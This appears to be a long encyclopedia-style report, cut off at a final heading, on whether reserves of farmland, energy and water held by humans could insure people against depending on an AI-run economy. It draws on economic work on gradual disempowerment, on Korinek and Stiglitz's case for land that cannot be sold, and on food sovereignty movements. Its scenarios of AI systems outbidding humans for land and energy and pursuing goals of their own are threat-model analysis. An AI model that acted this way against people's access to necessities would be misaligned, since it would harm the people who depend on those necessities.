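# Human-held farmland, energy and water as insurance against dependence on AI-run supply

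## What people need to live, and how they could come to depend on AI for it

Human-held reserves of food, energy and water are a proposed insurance against a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) runs most production. People in such a future might be safe from violence, and even rich on paper, but still have to buy bread, heat and water from suppliers they don't control. A household with its own well, or a country with its own farms and power stations, could rely on its own supplies if those suppliers raised their prices or lost interest in selling. The idea draws on older practices such as public granaries, strategic oil stocks and smallholdings. People disagree about whether it would work, what it would cost and whether anyone needs it.

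In this report, "biological necessities" means the goods people need to survive: food, clean water, and energy for warmth, cooking, pumping and farming. "The AI economy" means the part of the economy that AI systems own or run, even if humans hold shares in it.

### The quantities

A common reference diet supplies 2,500 kilocalories, or about 10.5 million joules, a day. That averages 121 watts, a little more than a bright incandescent light bulb draws. In *World Population Day* (2026), the U.S. Census Bureau projects that there will be 8.2 billion people in July 2026. Together they need about one terawatt (a trillion watts) of food energy, or slightly less, since small children eat less than adults. Farms already supply more than this, an average of 3,016 kilocalories per person per day in 2023 according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, though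 the African average was only 2,556 and people throw some of the food away.

According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), an average of 19 terawatts. The energy in everybody's food, about a terawatt, equals about 5 per cent of that. The total excludes food energy, which comes from sunlight by way of leaves, but includes the fuel for tractors, fertiliser plants, lorries and cookers. Fossil fuels made up 86 per cent of the supply.

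Land is a tighter constraint. FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports about 1,600 million hectares of cropland in 2023. That is 0.19 hectares a person, or a square plot about 44 metres on a side, down from 0.24 hectares in 2001. The 0.19 figure is not an estimate of the least a person could live on, because much of the harvest does not feed people directly. Animals ate 35 per cent of cereals in 2023, and 45 per cent of vegetable oil went to non-food uses, including biodiesel.

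Growing food is also a very inefficient way to collect energy. Getting 121 watts from 1,900 square metres works out to about 0.06 watts per square metre. As a rule of thumb, a solar farm yields several watts of electricity per square metre averaged over the year, which is on the order of a hundred times as much. Machines can run on that electricity even though people cannot eat it, so the difference affects who would pay more for a field.

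Growing a person's food takes far more water than the person drinks. *Domestic water quantity, service level and health* (Howard, Bartram and colleagues, 2020), a review for the World Health Organization, recommends at least 5.3 litres per person a day for drinking, which is enough for breastfeeding women who are moderately active in warm weather. About 20 litres often covers cooking and washing hands, face and food as well, but that figure rests on experience and expert opinion because there was too little evidence to set a minimum. People with one tap on their plot use about 50 litres each a day, which should also cover bathing and laundry. With several taps and a continuous supply, they use more than 100.

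Growing one person's food takes thousands of litres of water a day. *The Economics of Water*, by the Global Commission on the Economics of Water, puts the requirement at about 3,860 litres a day for a 2,500-kilocalorie diet with 14 per cent of its calories from animals. That total fits a rate of 1,000 litres per 1,000 kilocalories of plant food and 5,000 for animal food. The accompanying text gives lower rates, 500 and 4,000 litres, which would bring the total to about 2,400. Both totals fall within the range of 2,000 to 5,000 litres in FAO's *Water at a Glance*.

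Most of this water is rain that falls on fields. *AQUASTAT Water Data Snapshot 2025* (Hernández Lagana and Mejias Moreno, 2025) reports that people withdraw about 480 cubic metres each per year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, or 1,300 litres a day, and that farming takes 71 per cent of it. A well can supply drinking water wherever groundwater is within reach. Lifting 50 litres from a depth of 50 metres takes about 25 kilojoules, a quarter of one per cent of the energy in a person's daily food. Water for crops comes from rain on the land or from a river that the landholder has rights to use, and some countries have very little of either. Kuwait has 4.36 cubic metres of renewable water per person per year, or 12 litres a day. That is less than basic washing and cooking require, and Kuwaitis rely on desalinated seawater.

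### Three ways to lose affordable supply

People get these goods today by paying for them, and most can pay because they work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* on that link. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US gross domestic product, and payments for labour around 60 per cent. If AI replaces human labour, they argue, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and producers will lose their main reason to make what humans want, even if no AI system seizes anything. The milder result is relative disempowerment, in which humans stay wealthy in absolute terms but have less influence over the economy. The harsher one is absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

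The most direct way people could come to depend on AI is by being outbid for resources. If AI systems, or the firms behind them, buy land, energy and raw materials for their own purposes, prices rise for everybody, even while the output of other goods booms. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI gets more out of a resource than humans do, this alone creates pressure to move the resource away from human use. Economists have formal models of humans and AI competing for fixed resources. FAO puts the gross value of farm production at almost $900 a hectare, so a buyer who can earn several times that from the same land can outbid the farmer. Good soil may be safer than these figures suggest, since solar panels and data centres do not need it and can be built in a desert. Energy lacks this protection because fertiliser plants, pumps and heaters draw on the same supply as computers.

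A supplier can also overcharge customers who have no other source. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not include this route in its account of absolute disempowerment, but it follows from the ordinary economics of monopoly. Suppose that a day's food costs $1 per person to produce and deliver, and that one supplier serves a whole town. The townspeople can give up most other purchases when prices rise, but they cannot eat much less than 2,500 kilocalories a day for long. Even when food is plentiful, the supplier can therefore raise its price to the most they can pay or the cost of getting food another way, whichever is lower. Economists call that other way an outside option, meaning the alternative a party has if it refuses a deal. If the town could feed itself for $4 a day, it would have no reason to pay $5, provided that it could start producing before it went hungry. Competition among several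 suppliers would push the price back towards $1 even if the town had no farm, so the danger comes from having a single seller, or a few that act together. AI matters to the extent that it leads to such a market.

People could lose access to necessities through neglect, even if nobody outbids or overcharges them. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy so geared to AI activity that it fails to maintain the infrastructure and supply chains humans need to survive. As humans came to account for a shrinking share of spending, producers would switch to more profitable products. The change could be gradual and uneven. Goods that take a lot of physical resources would become more expensive first, and some necessities might later become unavailable in practice, while entertainment and other products of cheap AI cognitive work stayed plentiful. Water mains and grain terminals look especially exposed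 because their costs are mostly fixed. As customers leave, each remaining one must pay more, until the operator ends the service.

The more the rest of the economy grows, the smaller human demand would look beside it. If world energy supply rose tenfold and population stayed the same, the energy in everybody's food would equal half a per cent of the total. A market that small would be easy to overlook, but it would also be very cheap to serve, and one company, charity or government with a modest budget might keep it going.

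Kulveit and colleagues describe another mechanism, in which people lose any meaningful part in economic decisions. Markets might move too fast for humans to participate and grow too complex for anyone to regulate. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they can neither understand nor influence. This would not in itself cut off people's supplies, since the cattle are still fed, but it would take away people's means of noticing and correcting an emerging shortage. The passage gives only mechanisms, with no estimate of how likely absolute disempowerment is or when it might come, and Kulveit and colleagues say throughout that these things "might" or "could" happen.

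### Who runs farms, grids and waterworks in 2026

People still do most of the work of running farms, with considerable help from software. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) survey *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) found that 22 per cent of American farms used any precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27 per cent in 2023. This broad category includes satellite guidance, drones, electronic tags and milking robots. But the survey gives a smallholder with $1,000 of sales the same weight as a giant grain farm, so it probably understates how much food is produced with automated equipment. USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology* reports that 52 per cent of midsize farms and 70 per cent of large crop farms used self-steering tractors or harvesters in 2023. These machines hold a straight line across the field, usually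 with a driver still in the cab.

Driverless field work is still rare. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Quint Pottinger of Kentucky fitted a tractor with a driverless kit that now plants his 2,000 acres (about 800 hectares) of row crops. A similar kit from the machinery maker Agco can plan and carry out a simple field task once the farmer has given it a map, according to *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026). *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (FarmingUK, 2026) reports that high prices, poor rural connectivity and farmers' scepticism could slow adoption. Farms have come to rely on software faster for buying supplies than for field work. Half of American farms bought seed, fertiliser, parts or other inputs online in 2025, up from 32 per cent in 2023,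 according to USDA.

Electricity grids and waterworks have run under automatic control for decades. Control loops adjust generators every few seconds to keep a grid's frequency steady, relays cut off a faulty line faster than a person could react, and optimisation software works out which power stations should run. At a waterworks, controllers start pumps, move valves and dose chlorine. Most of this is conventional software that follows rules engineers wrote, not AI that learns or plans. Operators supervise it from control rooms and can override it. People also test the water, dig up leaking mains and restring lines after storms. But large grids have long depended on software, and been exposed to cyberattack, because no crew could balance them by hand.

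People also already depend on distant sellers for food and energy. Countries exported 20 per cent of the world's cereal production in 2023, up from 16 per cent in 2010, according to FAO. India imported 86 per cent of the oil it consumed in 2025, Europe 75 per cent and China 73 per cent, according to the Energy Institute, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 showed the risk of that dependence. These sellers are people, or firms and governments that people run, and they need customers and workers. Today's trade is therefore only a partial guide to depending on an AI economy that needed neither.

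### Four kinds of protection

A stored reserve is a stock of finished goods or fuel that runs out. Dry grain holds roughly 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, so one person needs about 270 kilograms for a year's calories. A productive reserve is land, water sources, generators and equipment that stay in human hands and can keep producing, but somebody must pay its standing cost, the yearly cost of keeping the capacity ready when nobody needs it. A household, a cooperative or a state can own either kind.

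An enclave is a territory or community that supplies its own necessities and could survive with its borders closed, though it may still trade in ordinary times. A financial claim is a share, bond, dividend right or public payment that entitles its holder to income but does not give them a farm or well.

These protections suit different dangers. Income from a financial claim helps most against being outbid, especially if it grows along with the AI economy. It helps less against a monopolist, who can raise prices to absorb it, and hardly at all when nobody is selling. A stock of grain helps against all three dangers, but only until it runs out. Working farms and wells give their owners an alternative when a supplier overcharges or disappears, as long as the owners can still get fuel, seed and spare parts and do not sell the land when a high bid comes. An enclave tries to do without those outside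 inputs as well, but its costs rise with every item it makes for itself.

One view is that the law should set aside land and energy that humans may use but never sell, because otherwise they will gradually sell them off. Supporters of food sovereignty and of personal independence believe people should control their own supply even when buying would be cheaper. Others propose that people own shares in the AI economy and trade for what they need, because they expect the income to buy far more food than people could grow on their own plots. The most pessimistic view is that people will keep any reserve, whether land, grain or shares, only until a stronger party wants it.

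## The case for reserving land and energy that humans may not sell

The economic case for a reserve that its owners cannot sell comes from the closing pages of *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017). Korinek and Stiglitz consider what would happen if AI systems surpassed human intelligence and people did not, or could not, own them. Machines and humans would then compete for the same limited land and energy. They expect humans to lose that competition in ordinary markets, without violence, and suggest that the law may have to stop people from selling the resources they start with. They call this part of the paper somewhat speculative and treat the remedy as a fallback, because they doubt that anyone could halt AI progress in time.

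### Two populations on the same land

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population grows until its resources per head fall to the bare minimum. Korinek and Stiglitz apply this idea to people and machines, treating each as a population that uses its labour to produce goods and uses goods to produce more of its members. People turn food and housing into children, and their biology changes slowly. Machines turn energy, silicon and aluminium into more machines, and for decades the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Machines are also overtaking people at producing goods.

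Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives the equations. Each population follows a growth rule, which for humans is

H in the next period = G(x) × H

where H is the number of humans and x is the amount of goods each of them uses. The more each person has, the faster the population grows. At one value of x, the subsistence level, G equals 1 and the population holds steady. Machines follow a rule of the same form, and their subsistence level is the energy and hardware it takes to maintain and replace them. In the simplest example, humans and machines produce a single good:

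Y = T^α × (aH + bM)^(1−α)

Here Y is total output, T is the fixed supply of land and energy, M is the number of machines, and a and b are the amounts of work that one human and one machine do. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Because the formula adds human and machine labour together, a machine can replace a person at any job.

In a competitive market each worker earns the value of the output it adds, so the ratio of human to machine pay is a to b. As long as machines earn more than their upkeep, their number grows. Since T is fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before, and pay falls until a machine earns only its upkeep, v. A human then earns v × a/b. If a machine does ten times a person's work and needs a tenth of a person's upkeep, the human wage falls to one hundredth of what a person needs to live. If machines also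 own land, they have more to spend on multiplying, and wages fall further.

Landowners gain from the same process, because their income is α × Y and output rises as machines multiply. If α is one third, doubling the work that machines do per unit of upkeep eventually quadruples the rent. In Korinek's best case for humans, people own all of T and the machines, "emancipated but broke", earn only their upkeep. If the machines are productive enough, the land can then support more people than it could without machines. The machines therefore need not be a threat in themselves, but people are in danger if their labour stops supporting them while somebody else owns the land.

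More generally, Korinek finds that human wages and the human population shrink towards zero if machines keep improving. He allows exceptions if AI systems have no property rights, need none of the resources that go into human goods, or cannot do without some human labour. AI may have little use for good soil, but it plainly needs energy, which human goods also require.

The result also depends on T staying fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that AI might lift one resource constraint after another, much as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels. They estimate that humans use energy equal to about 0.1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The current supply of 19 terawatts is closer to 0.01 per cent, so energy use could grow a great deal before sunlight limited it.

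They expect that AI will at first mostly need things that people hardly want for themselves, such as silicon, and that humans will benefit from its cheap output. Machines would bid seriously for land and energy only later. Even then people might not starve, but the human population would fall if enough parents decided that they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

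### A reservation for humans

People would enter this contest already owning some of the scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if the law stopped people from transferring those holdings, they could keep using them however high the price rose. This would create a human "reservation" in an AI-dominated world, provided that AI systems respected the property rights. Such property is usually called an inalienable holding, which its owner may use but may not sell or lose to a creditor.

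Owning farmland can protect a person's food supply when prices rise. Suppose one person buys 270 kilograms of grain a year, enough for a year's calories, and another grows the same amount on her own plot, which takes roughly 700 square metres at a yield of 4 tonnes a hectare. At 30 cents a kilogram, each person's grain is worth $81 a year. Then AI systems bid up the price of land, and grain rises tenfold to $3 a kilogram, so the buyer needs $810. If he has only $500 a year to spend on food, he gets 167 kilograms, or about 1,550 kilocalories a day, while the owner still eats the 270 kilograms she grows.

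But her reward for selling has also grown tenfold. Before farming costs, her plot used to yield a crop worth $81 a year and now yields one worth $810. If she discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, the plot is worth 20 times its annual crop to her, so the price rise has increased its value from $1,620 to $16,200.

Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why a landowner would be tempted to sell to an AI system. AI systems may discount future income less than people do, and so pay more for land. A system that discounts at 2 per cent would pay up to $40,500 for a plot whose crops bring in $810 a year. AI systems may also earn more from the land. If the same system can make $1,620 a year from the plot, it can bid up to $81,000.

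If she sells for $40,500 and invests the money at 5 per cent, she receives $2,025 a year, which buys 675 kilograms of grain. The plot grows only 270, so selling is not obviously a mistake. But if the price of grain rises tenfold again, her income will buy only 68 kilograms, while the plot would still have grown 270. Her children would face the same shortage, though they had no say in the sale. The case for a ban therefore rests partly on a forecast that the prices of necessities will rise faster than the returns sellers earn on their money. The case is even stronger if many sellers would spend the money instead of investing it.

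If fertiliser and diesel also cost ten times as much, she may have to sell part of the crop to pay for them and eat less, even though she owns the plot. She therefore needs energy on protected terms as well. Energy is harder to reserve than land, because fuel is gone once it is burned, while a field remains after the harvest. For this reason Korinek and Stiglitz would give humans permanent rights to use a flow of energy. World supply averages about 2.3 kilowatts a person. A right to that much power could be a fixed share of a power station's output, or land with solar panels on it. At 5 watts per square metre, the panels would need about 460 square metres a person, less than the grain plot.

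The same passage offers an alternative, which is to give people an income adjusted regularly to keep pace with resource prices. This would protect the buyer in the example as well as the owner, but only if the adjustment follows the right prices. Korinek expects the goods machines use to become cheaper faster than the goods people use, because the latter take more human labour. Suppose that AI services make up nine tenths of an official price index and halve in price, while food makes up one tenth and rises tenfold. The index rises only 45 per cent. An $81 grain allowance tied to it would rise to about $117 and buy 39 kilograms. To protect the buyer, the allowance would have to follow only the prices of food, heat and water.

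### How far wages might fall

People would have much less need for reserved land and energy if they could live on their wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means technology that can replace human workers at every task, including physical ones.

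His argument also starts from diminishing returns. Output depends on technology, labour, capital and land, and investment can increase all of these except land. If labour and capital double while land stays the same, output less than doubles, so each worker produces less and earns less. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below what a person needs, because people would die and labour would become scarce. AI workers remove that limit, so pay can fall to whatever the machines cost to run, which may be less than a human needs for food.

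How quickly wages fall towards subsistence depends on how much land and energy matter to production. If they account for a tenth of output and technology stands still, each doubling of labour and capital cuts wages by about 7 per cent. A worker who starts at 50 times subsistence would reach it only after about 56 doublings, an implausibly large increase in the workforce. However, Barnett's formula keeps land's share of output constant. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that the share grows over time if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, in which case wages could fall much sooner. Barnett also describes a short-run danger that has little to do with land, in which AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways that make labour productive.

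Better technology raises wages, and Barnett thinks it may outweigh these pressures for many years, but he doubts it can do so for ever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy begins to affect wages more than technology does.

Economists often answer such forecasts with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but denies that it guarantees a living wage. It implies that people can find paid work, but the pay may not cover a day's food. Fortune (2026) reported a Yale economist's more hopeful argument that average wages would be higher after AGI "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources". Compute is the computing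 power that AI runs on. Barnett's long-run case also treats land and energy as scarce, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is right.

Barnett says explicitly that he is forecasting wages, not welfare. People could live well on dividends, public payments or charity even if their labour were worth almost nothing, and he describes himself as broadly optimistic. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) goes further, predicting that wages will collapse while living standards rise sharply. It acknowledges that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives could live badly or even starve, but considers this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Barnett's argument therefore supports the diagnosis behind the reservation much better than the reservation itself.

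### Limiting what AI may use

The economics writer Noah Smith proposes a related remedy, although he is known in this debate for arguing that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI could do every job better. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on his blog, Noahpinion, he explains that this argument depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people.

Smith gives the example of a quantity of compute that could produce $1,000 of value by doing an hour of a doctor's work, or $2,000 by doing an engineer's. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour. It still pays to hire the human, because using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. This works because a human doctor uses no compute. But people and machines both use energy. If AI's owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid the price of energy so high that people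 cannot afford fuel or food. Smith compares people in that position to horses, which kept their comparative advantage at pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but needed land and human labor that had become more profitable to use elsewhere. He thinks governments would probably step in before people starved. He adds that chip factories have become so expensive that such costs may limit compute long before energy does.

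In the new preface he reads his essay as a case for some limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. If such a cap keeps AI from bidding up energy, it lowers bills for everyone who buys energy, including people who own nothing, whereas a reservation directly protects only those who hold some of the reserved land or energy. But under a cap on data centres, AI could still use land and power for other things, such as robot factories, and one country's cap does little to hold down the prices of food and fuel that trade on world markets.

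By August 2026 Smith had put the choice more directly. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* proposes either redistributing the income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for exclusively human use. Data centres already used more than 7 per cent of American electricity. New York paused their construction in July and Texas followed in August, and in one poll 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built near them. Smith supports limits in the long run but warns that broad bans now would cost jobs and savings, because data centre construction was the main source of American growth. His objection is about timing, and it would apply less strongly to a rule that protected existing farmland and household power without stopping new building.

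### Most people have no land to keep

The owner in the grain example is safe because she happens to have a plot, but most people hold very little land, even though humanity as a whole holds nearly all of it. According to FAO, ILC and CIRAD's *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), states own and manage 28 per cent of the world's land, and private individuals and corporations own 18 per cent. Another 42 per cent is customary land, which Indigenous peoples and other communities hold by tradition, often without papers. Official records show ownership or use rights for only 35 per cent of all land, so a ban on sales would often have to start without an agreed list of owners.

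Farmland is concentrated in few hands. The largest tenth of landholders operate 89 per cent of it, while the 85 per cent of farmers with less than two hectares manage 9 per cent, according to FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026). Those figures exclude people with no farm. When they are counted, the richest tenth of the rural population holds 60 per cent of the value of farmland and the poorer half holds 3 per cent, according to CIRAD's *A new report reveals land inequality is worse than we thought*. In India, 46 per cent of rural households own no land, according to Rediff's *Rural India's Land Inequality* (2026). These rural figures don't include city dwellers without farmland.

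A ban that froze today's holdings would protect large landowners best and leave those Indian households with nothing to fall back on. Those households also live outside the rich democracies where Barnett and his co-authors think the risk is small. One answer is to hand out land before imposing the ban. There is enough in principle, since present cropland comes to 0.19 hectares a person and the grain plot needs about 0.07. Politically, though, it would be one of the largest land reforms in history, and many of the new owners would live far from their plots.

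Korinek and Stiglitz propose limits on selling land to AI entities, which would leave people free to buy it from one another. People without land could then buy some without competing against AI bidders. But the law would have to define an AI entity. Korinek describes high-technology corporations as forerunners of artificial agents, because they absorb growing resources while their shareholders have limited control. If the law barred only machines, a company with human shareholders and AI management could still buy farmland, but barring all companies would exclude many ordinary family farms that are run as companies.

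### Whether owners may lease

A ban on sales could help even people with no land, depending on how it lets owners use theirs. If the reserved fields can feed everybody and owners may use them only to grow food for people, competing farmers can sell their surplus only to people. The price then stays close to the cost of growing the food, and the tenfold rise in the example doesn't happen. At 4 tonnes a hectare, growing 270 kilograms of grain for each of 8.2 billion people would take about 550 million hectares, roughly a third of present cropland. The rule would also have to stop farmers from selling crops as fuel, or rising energy prices would raise food prices too.

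This protection would cost owners money, because they could no longer profit from the rising value of their land by selling it. Leasing would let them profit while keeping their title. If an AI system offers an owner $1,620 a year for her plot, she can accept, buy her grain for $810 and keep the other $810. But fields leased to AI grow no food, so as more owners accept, grain becomes scarcer and people without land pay more for it. Korinek and Stiglitz do not mention leases, although the rule on leasing would largely decide whether their reservation fed anyone besides its owners. A long lease can also amount to a sale. FAO, ILC and CIRAD note that states sometimes assign public land to private users permanently while remaining its legal owners.

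Governments could let owners lease, and could share out the rent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend a similar approach, taxing the income from fixed resources such as unimproved land, especially where ownership is unequal. The tax does not discourage production, because the supply of land is fixed. If machines came to own most capital and spent it on goals of their own, Korinek and Lockwood would tax that capital too, at about 4 per cent a year in their simplest model. They acknowledge that separating pure rent from the return on improvements is difficult in practice.

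If everyone received an equal share of the rent on all cropland, each person would receive the rent on 0.19 hectares. That would always cover the rent on the 0.07 hectares that grow a person's grain, whether a hectare rented for $100 a year or $100,000. The payment would follow land prices, as the indexed income that Korinek and Stiglitz suggest is meant to do, and it would reach people who had never owned farmland. It would not by itself cover fertiliser, fuel or labour, and like any income it would be weak protection against a monopolist or a lack of sellers.

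## The case from food sovereignty and personal independence

Some people would want to control their own land and water even if a dividend could buy them more food than they could grow. They object to dependence itself, because whoever controls a person's food has power over that person even when prices are low. Peasant movements make this argument on behalf of nations and communities, under the name "food sovereignty". Some political philosophers make a similar argument on behalf of individuals, who may also need protection from their own communities.

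### Control over food as well as enough of it

Governments usually aim for food security, which means that everyone can get enough safe and nutritious food at all times, regardless of who grows it or where. Via Campesina, an international movement of peasants, farm workers and Indigenous peoples, went further in *The Right to Produce and Access to Land* (1996), claiming that each nation has a right to maintain its own capacity to produce its basic foods. The movement issued the text in Rome during FAO's World Food Summit, which had excluded it.

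Via Campesina wanted governments to give landless people, especially women, ownership of the land they work, and to return territories to Indigenous peoples. It wanted a ban on patenting seeds. It also wanted lenders to secure loans against a farm's production capacity instead of its land, so that a farmer could fall into debt without losing the farm. That comes close to making the land inalienable, although Via Campesina was worried about banks and trade and did not ask for a ban on selling land.

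Much of the 1996 text concerns food that is too cheap. Via Campesina wanted exporters to stop selling subsidised food abroad because cheap imports displaced local production. AI-run farms could have the same effect. If they sold bread for twenty years at half of what human farmers needed to charge, few human farms would be left when the price rose. Import limits and regulated prices keep farms going through the cheap years, so they are one way to pay the ongoing cost of keeping productive farms in reserve. Shoppers bear that cost, which weighs most on poor households because they spend the largest share of their income on food.

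In February 2007 more than 500 delegates from over 80 countries met in Mali and revised the idea of food sovereignty. The Nyéléni (2007) declaration assigns the right to peoples instead of nations, and the management of land, water, seeds and livestock to those who produce food. This matters in practice because a government could feed its nation from state farms over which villagers had no say. The delegates also described food sovereignty as a kind of "insurance" that helps communities recover from disasters and conflicts, which is close to the purpose of a reserve.

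None of this requires complete self-sufficiency. The agroecology researcher Michel Pimbert quotes a definition from Via Campesina's website under which peoples decide how self-reliant they want to be, and food sovereignty "does not negate trade".

A town that one AI company feeds well and cheaply has food security but no food sovereignty. Singapore imports more than 90 per cent of its food and hunger there is rare, so Via Campesina's claim that sovereignty is a precondition for genuine food security is too strong for today's world. But Singapore can buy from many countries and sells things that those countries want. A population whose work nobody wanted would have no such exports, and might not have many suppliers to choose from.

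Governments took up parts of the programme in the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Peasants* (2018), which passed by 121 votes to 8, with 54 abstentions. Article 15 gives peasants and other rural workers the right to determine their own food and agriculture systems, which many states already call the right to food sovereignty. Under Article 17, rural people may hold land individually or collectively, and states are to carry out agrarian reform where appropriate, limit excessive concentration of land, and give groups such as landless peasants priority when allocating public land. Under Article 19, farmers may save, use, exchange and sell seed from their own harvests.

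A patented seed variety may improve food security by raising yields, but also reduce farmers' control by obliging them to go back to the patent holder for more seed. Lee (2007), in *Food Security and Food Sovereignty*, uses disputes over plant genetic resources to show this tension between the two goals.

The UN declaration is not a treaty, so it does not by itself bind governments, and those that act on it may be sued. According to South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental policy institute of developing countries, transnational corporations often bring multimillion-dollar lawsuits against states that try to protect peasant territories, and some governments delay land redistribution because they fear such suits. A government that reserved land to keep it from AI companies could face similar lawsuits if it had promised to compensate foreign investors.

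### What the movement says about AI in farming

Digital technology features prominently in the movement's recent texts. In September 2025 more than 700 delegates from over 100 countries attended the third Nyéléni forum in Kandy, Sri Lanka. Nyéléni's *The Kandy Declaration* (2025), which came out of the forum, calls on food sovereignty campaigners to join forces with movements for health, climate justice and a solidarity economy. RIPESS Europe, a solidarity-economy network, describes the declaration as a stand against land and water grabbing, corporate monopolies over seeds, land and knowledge, and "digital and genetic enclosure", meaning the conversion of shared data and genes into private property.

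The forum also led to a longer programme, which the movements launched in June 2026, according to Capire's *Global convergence for systemic transformation* (2026). It includes a section on energy sovereignty (Nyéléni Newsletter, *3rd nyéléni forum*), which the 1996 and 2007 declarations did not demand, so it comes closer than they did to covering the full range of biological necessities. The organisers' summary, Nyéléni's *The Common Political Action Agenda*, uses "digital colonialism" to describe how a few corporations turn data about farms, health and land into profit and power.

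ETC Group, which monitors new technologies, works closely with the movement on this. At a meeting it organised with the Alliance for Food Sovereignty in Africa and the African Technology Assessment Platform, participants also warned of "digital colonialism". According to The Cooperator, they argued that AI, robotics, sensors and synthetic biology are together deepening social inequalities. A related complaint, in an article carried in FAO's Agroecology Knowledge Hub, is that foreign donors and technology companies promote tools that turn African farmers into mere users while decisions move far from the land.

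The CSIPM, through which civil society groups and Indigenous peoples take part in the UN's Committee on World Food Security, had earlier described how this dependence could arise (CSIPM, 2023). Companies collect data from farms for free, analyse it and sell the results back to farmers. Food prices fall, and small farmers who cannot keep up eventually leave farming. Those who stay buy bundled systems that are hard to abandon, and as automation takes over, they lose the skill to farm without it.

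The loss of skill is the most serious of these problems for a human-held reserve. A family could own its fields outright and still be unable to plant them if the software stopped, because nobody remembered how. The movement prefers agroecology, farming that relies on compost, local seeds and mixed crops. The declaration of its 2015 forum, reproduced in Agricultural Justice Project's *Topics in focus*, says that agroecology drastically reduces what farmers must buy from industry, and that farmers should learn it from one another.

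Some critics would keep AI on farms but change who owns it. According to FAO's summary, another article on the hub recommends cooperative control of data and open-source tools instead of rejecting digital technology. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also want to treat AI as a commons, and they prefer tools that increase people's autonomy to AI agents that act on their own.

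Many officials see AI mainly as a way to make food systems fairer and more resilient. Participants in an investment session summarised by the UN Food Systems Hub took this view, but they acknowledged that farmers often distrust the companies involved and that only a quarter of the world's farms have 3G or 4G access. For now, most farms would struggle to depend on an online AI service. The food sovereignty movement objects to the corporations that own the technology, not to AI systems with aims of their own, but a farmer who cannot plant without a supplier's software is in much the same position whether people or AI run the supplier.

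### The power to say no

The political philosopher Karl Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, argues that a person without property cannot be free. A free person, unlike a slave or serf, has what Widerquist (2024), in *Why We Demand an Unconditional Basic Income*, calls the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people. A person without property needs food, water and shelter to stay alive, and all of these come from land and other natural resources. But other people already own the land, and the law stops her from taking what she needs from it. She must therefore do something for an owner in return, and although she can choose which owner to serve, she cannot refuse them all.

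Widerquist illustrates this with a casino in Nevada. While open land surrounds it, people who dislike the games can stay out. Twenty years later, casinos own the whole state. Each owner can truthfully tell visitors they are free to leave, but they can only go to another casino, and they cannot eat or sleep without working for a casino or for somebody a casino has paid.

His remedy is an unconditional basic income, a regular payment that everyone receives whether or not they work. Land could in principle serve the same purpose. The title of his third chapter, "Forty Acres and a Mule?", refers to the plots that the Union army set aside for freed slaves in 1865. President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of that land to its former owners, and many freed people had to work for landowners again. But a plot is little use to someone who lives in a city or cannot farm. Money lets her buy food and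 shelter without working for anyone, and she can still rent a field if she prefers. BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, presents his case for cash as a judgement about present social and economic conditions, so the judgement could change if those conditions did.

A common objection is that people who take the payment without working live off those who work. Widerquist answers that nobody asked people without property to agree to rules that shut them out of the land. The objection would also be weaker if machines did nearly all the work, because there would be little left for recipients to do.

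Cash gives people the power to refuse only while food stays affordable. Suppose a woman receives $20 a day and spends $12 on housing, heat and other needs. She lives in the town from the earlier example, where one supplier can produce and deliver a day's food for $1. If it charges $1, she has $7 left and can turn down any job. If it charges $10, she is $2 short and has to find someone who will pay her to work. The government could raise her payment by $9, but the supplier could then raise its price again, and the extra money would go to the supplier.

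If the town could fall back on feeding itself for $4 a day, her needs would cost at most $16, so the original $20 would be enough. The example therefore supports adding a reserve to a basic income where the government can secure neither competing suppliers nor an enforceable price cap. She would not need to own a plot herself.

In Widerquist's argument, the poor end up serving property owners because the owners want their labour. If AI systems did every useful job more cheaply than people, owners might want nothing from the poor. Refusing to work would then put no pressure on anyone, though the income or land that let people refuse would still keep them alive.

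### Rulers who no longer need workers

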